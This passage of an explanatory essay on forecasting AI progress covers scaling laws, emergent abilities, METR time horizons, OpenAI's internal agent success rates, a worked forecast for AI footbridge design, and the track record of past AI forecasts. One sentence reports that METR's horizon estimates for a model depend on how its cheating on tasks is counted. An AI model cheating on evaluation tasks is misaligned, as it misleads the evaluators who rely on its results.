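Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, for example from 2 to 1.78. OpenAI later used a similar formula to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

GPT-4's abilities were harder to predict. In one test, a model has to judge whether making a bet was the right decision when the odds were terrible but the bet happened to pay off. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, because they judged the bet by its result. GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered correctly, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the earlier models' results.

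*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as training compute increased by several orders of magnitude. The version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 80% to 90% to 99%. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, the model's score rises from 33% to 59% to 95%. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually. More than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of benchmarks occurred under just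 two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

This explains the jumps, but they still matter to the town, which needs a completely correct design. With 20 independent steps, the same rise in accuracy per step would take the share of correct bridges from 1% to 12% to 82%. A forecaster who tracked only the share of correct bridges would see almost no progress for a long time and then very fast progress. She would forecast better if she also counted correct steps, though she would still need to know how often errors occur together and how many the agent catches.

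Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that the importance of a given score also depends on the task. A model that makes a scientific breakthrough once in a thousand attempts would be extremely valuable, but an agent that designs a safe footbridge at the same rate would be useless to most towns.

### How often task scores can be predicted

Better scoring rules alone don't make task scores predictable, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model succeeds on a multiple-choice question if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every other option. To predict its score, researchers also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options, which don't change regularly with scale.

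Suppose a small model gives the correct type of bridge a probability of 30% and the most tempting wrong type 25%, while a larger model gives them 40% and 45%. The larger model is better at predicting the correct answer, but it chooses the wrong one.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) measures how common such irregularities are. Scores on individual tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of the cases examined. On other tasks, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Small changes to the experimental setup could also change the trend completely.

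These models were mostly small, and a small model that guesses on every question will show no trend even if a larger one would. The studies also concern pre-training and short questions, so the 39% doesn't apply directly to an agent that works for hours. But averages have been easier to predict. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error over a set of tasks from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. An average can follow a smooth line even when many of its tasks don't, because their irregularities partly cancel out.

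### Other fields can be far behind software

The gaps between fields can be large. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would therefore have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use. EngiWorld's results also show that an agent can do well with typed commands and very badly with a mouse.

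Horizons in most of the fields grew at rates similar to the seven-month doubling METR had found in software, which is good evidence that progress isn't confined to programming. But the horizon for self-driving, one of the few physical tasks in the study, doubled only about every 20 months. The data came from Tesla's driving system, which isn't a language model, so this is at best a hint about what happens when mistakes have physical consequences.

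Messy tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, are also harder than tidy ones. Witkin notes that in METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are from March 2025 or earlier, so the figure is out of date. METR also found that models were improving at a similar pace on both halves, so the low score was evidence that they lagged on messy tasks, but not that their progress there had stalled.

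Tasks that require judgement are harder to place on a trend line. For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

There was still some progress. METR described the best models' work on evaluation design as "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and Claude Opus 5.5's as "borderline above the bar". This fits the first finding if a design can pass METR's bar without being one its staff would use. However, the change between these ratings can't be converted into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

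Developers also find it harder to train models on these tasks. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Collecting such ratings takes much longer than running code, and raters may disagree. Step 5 of the footbridge project, choosing the type of structure, is similarly hard to judge. Two good engineers may prefer different bridges, and the town may learn which was better only after years of use and maintenance.

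### From 25% to 79% inside one company

AI research is probably one of the fields where agents should do best, because it is largely software work and the developers use the agents themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

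The averages hide large differences between kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success rates differed less between broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

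The overall figure of "nearly half" of tasks completed is far too high a forecast for writing code to run models, and far too low for monitoring training. Even knowing that a task is software work wouldn't improve the forecast much, since the last three rows of the table are also software work. Task length may explain part of the difference, because checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing a complicated program.

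The increase since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose that half of all tasks are monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and half are code for running models, where they succeed 25% of the time. The average success rate is 52%. If researchers then raise monitoring to 70% of tasks, the average rises to 63% although the agents haven't improved. Researchers could also give harder work to better agents, in which case the figures would understate how much the agents have improved.

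OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) contains the company's earlier figures, for January to July, which also counted successes in which people had helped. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded and how long each task would have taken a person. The figures left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had intervened at least once. The strict footbridge question doesn't allow such help.

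iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers consider people better than models at choosing which ideas to pursue and at judging the quality of code and data, though one of them doubted that this advantage would last long. According to TechRadar, even work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct.

### Are benchmarks 33 times too optimistic?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that these internal data show that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. In his comparison, described earlier, the benchmark-based 80% horizon at OpenAI was about nine hours, 33 times the real-world horizon of 16 minutes. At Google it was about six hours, 41 times the real-world horizon of nine minutes. He derives the benchmark-based horizons from capability index scores, using the rule of thumb that a five-point gain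 on Epoch AI's index corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon.

The 16-minute horizon already includes Naam's adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. For example, if nobody could have completed 10% of the requests, an agent that completes 72% of all requests completes 80% of the possible ones. Without the adjustment, the horizon would be shorter. Naam writes that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

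METR's way of timing people could explain much of the gap. Witkin reports that when METR tested tasks from its own code, engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the professionals METR hired for the same tasks. OpenAI's estimates of human time may be closer to the time an experienced employee would need. If so, correcting for experience would reduce the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to between 2-fold and 8-fold. METR and OpenAI could then both be roughly right about agents, since they would be comparing them with people of different experience.

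Both sides of the comparison are uncertain, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from an index, and an AI classifier estimated the human times in the internal data. But the results are consistent with Naam's main point. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, although people disagree about what the difference means. Naam's comparison is more relevant to the town, because the town's alternative to an agent is an engineer who has designed bridges before.

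Naam also argues that the gap is growing, and this matters more for a five-year forecast. At 80% success, he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. OpenAI's two averages allow a rough check. The table below fits METR's logistic curve to them, and treats the tasks in each range as if they all had the length in the middle of it (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes):

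| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

By this estimate, agents quickly got better at sometimes completing long tasks, but barely improved at completing short ones reliably. The curve became flatter, as METR's did when models began to solve its longest tasks. A forecaster who needs high reliability should therefore worry about Naam's argument even if she thinks the 50% horizon is growing about as fast as METR's trend suggests.

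This check is very rough. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than both ranges that OpenAI's averages cover. Rounding in the March averages alone could shift the March figure by about four minutes either way, as much as the whole increase. The 80% horizon may therefore not have grown at all, or may have been doubling about every eight months. A change in the kinds of tasks that researchers delegate could also flatten the curve.

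### From a gap to a lag

If two fields improve at the same rate, a gap between them is just a delay. A field whose horizon is F times shorter reaches today's software level after log₂F doublings. With a doubling time of D months, the lag is

lag = D · log₂F

| Gap | Doublings | Lag at 3.6 months per doubling | Lag at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 8-fold | 3 | 11 months | 21 months |
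| 33-fold | 5 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |

So Naam's 33-fold gap for OpenAI would delay progress by only one and a half to three years. Even a field 100 times behind would reach today's software level before the end of 2031 in both cases. This is a strong argument against inferring from poor results today that agents won't be useful in five years, but a weaker one for expecting reliable footbridge design, which probably requires longer and more reliable work than agents can do in software today.

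The calculation also fails if the two fields improve at different rates. Suppose that software horizons double every 3.6 months, those in another field double every seven months, and the gap today is 33-fold. After a year, the software horizon has grown tenfold and the other 3.3-fold, so the gap is about 100-fold and the lag has grown from 35 months to 47. The lag will keep growing by almost a year every year. The slower field will still reach any given level eventually, but the forecaster has to use that field's own rate to predict when.

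The 80% horizon at the end of 2031, 62 months after OpenAI's October data, depends heavily on the doubling rate. Starting from 16 minutes, it would reach about 20 working years if it doubled every 3.6 months, 120 hours if it doubled every seven months, and under three hours if it doubled every 19 months. If a footbridge takes an engineer 300 hours, only the fastest of these rates would make the horizon long enough, and 80% is still well below the 95% that the strict question requires. These figures are also for AI research, and no comparable series exists yet for structural engineering.

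### Four conditions for the footbridge

A forecaster can make her uncertainty easier to examine by splitting the forecast into parts. Suppose that agents will design footbridges reliably by the end of 2031 if four conditions hold. She gives each one a probability on the assumption that the conditions before it hold. The numbers are illustrative:

1. General progress continues at about the current pace: 0.8.
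2. Structural engineering follows, with a lag short enough to fit into five years: 0.7.
3. Reliability rises far enough, and not just the 50% horizon: 0.6.
4. Agents have the engineering software and data they need: 0.8.

The probability that all four conditions hold is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 27%. She thinks each condition is more likely than not to hold, but expects at least one to fail. If she became certain that general progress would continue, the probability would rise only to 34%. If she instead became 90% confident about reliability, it would rise to 40%. She would therefore learn more from repeated tests of agents on real designs than from another year of data on software horizons.

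Forecasts of this kind can be badly wrong. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump an overall chance of about 2%. He won the nomination the following year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, later used this forecast as an example of what he called the "multiple-stage fallacy".

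Part of the problem is that the stages are correlated. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so he should get much better odds at the fourth. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier successes into account, but people tend to judge each stage as if they had learned nothing from the ones before.

If each of the four footbridge probabilities was estimated without taking the other conditions into account, the probability that all four hold could be anything from 0 to 60%, depending on how the conditions are related. The 27% then depends on assuming that the conditions are independent, which they probably aren't. Rapid general progress would make success in engineering more likely, for example because AI could write the checking programs and the links to engineering software that agents lack today.

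Suppose that there is an even chance of a world in which AI greatly speeds up such work and one in which it doesn't:

| Condition | Fast world | Slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General progress continues | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Structural engineering follows | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Reliability is high enough | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Tools and data are available | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| All four | 69% | 7% | 38% |

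The averages are the same as before, but the chance of success is now 38%.

The list may also leave out ways to succeed. A breakthrough could make up for slow general progress. Or a company could build a specialised agent for small steel footbridges, with a limited choice of structures and a program that checks every step, long before agents can do structural engineering in general. If such routes have a 10% chance of working when the four conditions don't all hold, the total probability of success rises from 38% to 44%.

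But the list may leave out requirements too. The strict question requires an agent on public sale that costs less than $500 per design. If there is an 80% chance that somebody will sell one at that price once agents are good enough, the 44% falls to 36%. A forecaster can always raise the number by thinking of another route or lower it by adding another condition, so she should add only those she would have included before she saw the result, and compare the total with her overall impression.

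A forecaster can expect a great deal of progress and still be unsure about footbridges. If 20 classes of engineering problem each have the original 27% chance of being solved by 2031, and the outcomes are independent, about five will be solved on average, and the chance that at least one will be is 99.8%. If we instead use the fast and slow worlds from the table, with independent outcomes within each world, the average is about 14 classes in the fast world and one or two in the slow one, and the overall chance of at least one is 89%. Under both sets of assumptions, a forecaster offered even odds should bet that agents will solve some of these classes, but bet against any particular one.

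## How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters of AI progress have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them. The common belief that they overestimate practical use is only partly right. The record covers few separate episodes, so it is weak evidence about whether a forecast for 2031 will be too high or too low.

### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the highest AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The hardest was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

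| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The participants hadn't expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, the ranges it considered 90% likely to contain them. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The group gave about a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

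Google published the 50.3% MATH result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been slightly too high instead of far too low.

Forecasters did better in the next round. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compares his own predictions with the results for June 2023. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Hypermind's crowd again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. But the crowd on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* predicted slightly too high a score. Its median for the same date was 76.3%, and the result was just below its 25th percentile.

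In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon any model would have at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was about 15, and her 80th was about 40. METR's long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By early March, she expected the year-end horizon to exceed 100 hours.

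Her January forecast was probably too low, but we can't be sure from METR's measurements. METR made three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol by counting cheating in different ways. One is below her 20th percentile and the other two are above her 80th.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting on general questions. The two groups performed about equally well on the 38 questions about AI, pandemics and other risks that resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute has also found that both kinds of forecaster underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts.

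The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel may be repeating the mistake of its earlier one. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent scores that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts varied widely for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult competitive programming problems, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. The low forecasts look wrong, but 2030 is more than three years away and they haven't yet been proved wrong.

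The same panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. About a year later, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, using Claude. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

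If the proof stands, the event happened about 14 years before the deadline. The panel gave no probability for 2026, but a 60% chance over 15 years works out to about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant. A forecaster who expected progress to speed up would have given the first year a lower chance.

Some of the disagreement has been about when AI would match the best human forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. By November 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI systems equalled or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election, so Cowen was right about those. Researchers still considered the systems worse than top superforecasters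 on conditional questions, such as how the winner would affect the economy.

### Forecasts that were too high

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human abilities. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a self-assessment from early 2026, estimated that progress on quantifiable measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

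The grade depends on how the authors combined the measures. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first. They later put the overall pace at about 75% as well.

The average also combined very different results. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one participant noted that AI's effect on the speed of software developers was 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while the revenue of leading AI companies was 80% of what it had predicted. Revenue later exceeded the scenario's prediction.

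Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the forecasters thought progress would probably be slower, so progress at 65% of its pace doesn't show that their forecasts were bad. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also had a good record. The same post describes his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as reading like a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed.

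Metaculus users also seem to have been too optimistic about "weakly general AI". Their median forecast moved later between 2025 and July 2026, when it was 23 August 2028. The question is still open, and its date is an odd measure of progress. One condition is learning to play the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of practice, and a capable enough model could exist for years before anybody tests it on that game.

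A forecast about self-driving cars was much more clearly wrong. In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year. It began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise. Another company, Waymo, solved a limited version of the problem by Musk's deadline. In October 2020, it opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix, with far fewer cars than he had forecast.

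### Are benchmarks underestimated and practical use overestimated?

These cases fit a popular view that forecasters expect too little of benchmark scores and too much of practical use. A survey by AI Digest, which runs yearly forecasts of AI progress, is a better test because the same 421 people answered both kinds of question about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

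| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
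| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. Even some of the best participants overestimated progress on that benchmark. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer, who came tenth of 413, had his worst result relative to other participants on that question.

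Forecasts of real-world effects missed in both directions. Contrary to the popular view, public concern was less than a third of the median forecast, while revenue was almost twice the forecast. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. The companies' combined revenue rate was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Tripling it, the high end of what many participants assumed, would have given $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

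"Practical use" also covers very different outcomes. Revenue grows when customers pay for a product, whether or not it makes them much more productive. Musk's robotaxis had to be safe on public roads, and the 17% figure in AI 2027 depended on developers finishing their work faster. Forecasters overestimated both but underestimated how much customers would pay. An engineer can't sign a footbridge design just because the town is willing to buy it, so the footbridge is more like the robotaxi.

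Epoch AI suggests that the participants did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. This shortage is a bigger problem for physical engineering, where nobody has a long record of how often agents' designs pass an engineer's review.

There are far fewer independent cases than forecasts, because the same advances affected several forecasts at once. Better language models raised both the MATH and the MMLU scores in 2022, reasoning models raised several of the 2025 benchmarks, and the rapid progress of 2026 affected the results of both Cotra's forecast and the panel's. Including the 2023 round, there are about four episodes in software and mathematics, plus the robotaxis. If forecasters were equally likely to be too high or too low, all four episodes would still go the same way one time in eight. The actual results for 2023 and 2025 were mixed.

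One wrong assumption can also spoil a careful forecast. In 2020 Cotra built a model of when AI would transform the economy. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, finds that she was close on spending and the price of computation but assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, when the figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold.

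People are also more likely to write about a surprising miss than about a forecast that was roughly right, so a list of known cases exaggerates how often forecasters fail badly.

### Calibration and single misses

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. About 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance should happen, and about one result in ten should fall outside her 90% intervals. If none ever does, her intervals are too wide.

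A missed forecast is therefore not always a mistake. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours. If it did, the forecast could still be well calibrated, because events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

Hypermind's 2022 misses are stronger evidence. If the crowd had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more would have fallen outside their 90% intervals only 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU scores tend to rise together, and if both results always fell outside their intervals together, that would happen 10% of the time. Hypermind also limited how wide some intervals could be, which may have made the crowd look more confident than it was. Steinhardt thinks most novice forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% interval needs to be.

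Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. Suppose one forecaster's 80% predictions come true 80% of the time, while another's come true only 60% of the time. On ten such predictions, the overconfident forecaster has a 17% chance of getting at least eight right, and the well-calibrated one has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. Anyone who ranks the two on a yearly list of ten predictions can easily put them in the wrong order.

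The Brier score measures both how well calibrated probabilities are and how informative they are. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in three areas during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the Brier score is (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²)/3, or 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the result is unimpressive, but with only three questions it could easily be bad luck.

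Deciding whether a forecast came true also takes judgment. The State of AI Report (2026) graded its own ten predictions from the previous year as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so its success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how the partial hits are counted. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight claims from a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. Cotra had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she describes deciding that AI had proved her wrong, then finding the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

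A single miss is more informative when the forecaster had nearly ruled the event out. In August 2026, even the fastest version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. METR's study of Anthropic then implied a speedup of about 1.7-fold. Suppose someone had been 90% confident that the model was sound, and a better model would have given the event a 40% chance. If METR's estimate is right, her confidence should fall to 47%. But that estimate is also uncertain, and her confidence should fall less if she doubts it.

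### Where forecasters stand in December 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its AI forecasts later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An "Automated Coder" exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts only slightly earlier.

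Forecasts changed much more after METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. A company with such a system would rather use AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median forecast was about 2030. The group calculates that AI's speedup of research is now about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which they had judged too fast at the start of the year.

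Lifland and colleagues reached similar dates by several methods, from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods use much of the same evidence from Anthropic, including METR's estimate and employees' reports of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The group also warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

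Revising a forecast after strong evidence is reasonable, but a forecaster who can already tell which way her next revision will go should make it now. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that many people who changed their minds after METR's study should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the speedup. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Many people had expected less progress in 2026. For example, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, according to Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

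Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, has made the most alarming statements. Mother Jones quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. Nobody can score this forecast because it doesn't include a number. If nothing of the kind has happened by May 2027, that would count against a forecast of 50% more than one of 10%, and "reasonable chance" could mean either.

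Sceptics doubt the evidence as well as the conclusions. Mother Jones cites a critic who thinks METR's report leaves out too much because of Anthropic's redactions. OpenAI published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. Both findings could be correct because they concern different companies, but OpenAI's makes it harder to infer from Anthropic alone that the whole field is accelerating.

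Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely and criticised the company for not making intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

### Different definitions and different expectations

Forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different events. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. The expert panel's median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is decades later, but it is for a more demanding event.

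| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone are better than the best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 |
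| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests, including a video game | Median August 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116, as jdinkla notes in a list of such predictions. The two dates should be fairly close, because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Both come from the same survey, so the 69-year gap can't be due to different people having different expectations.

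Definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the panel. Both forecast AI that can do nearly all non-physical work. The panel only requires AI to beat 90% of professionals, while the AI Futures Project requires it to beat top experts. On this point the panel's event should come earlier, but its median is more than 20 years later. The panel's experts also gave only an 80% chance that the event would happen before 2100, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

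The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's study. But the study moved Lifland's forecast by about three years, and a change of the same size would still leave the panel's median in the late 2040s. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from disagreement about whether AI that speeds up AI research will lead quickly to AI that can do everything else.

People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about what those scores will lead to, and short-term accuracy can't yet settle that disagreement. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later.

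None of these forecasts is about footbridges, but some have implications for them. AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks could presumably design a footbridge, so someone who gives such AI a 50% chance of existing before 2028 should give at least a 50% chance that AI will be able to design footbridges by the end of 2031. The strict question could still resolve as no if nobody sells such a system for under $500 a design.

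The panel's median of 2050 doesn't set a similar upper limit, because it is for AI excelling in every non-physical occupation, and the last one AI masters determines the date. An expert could, without contradiction, give that a 5% chance by 2031 and give footbridges a 40% chance.
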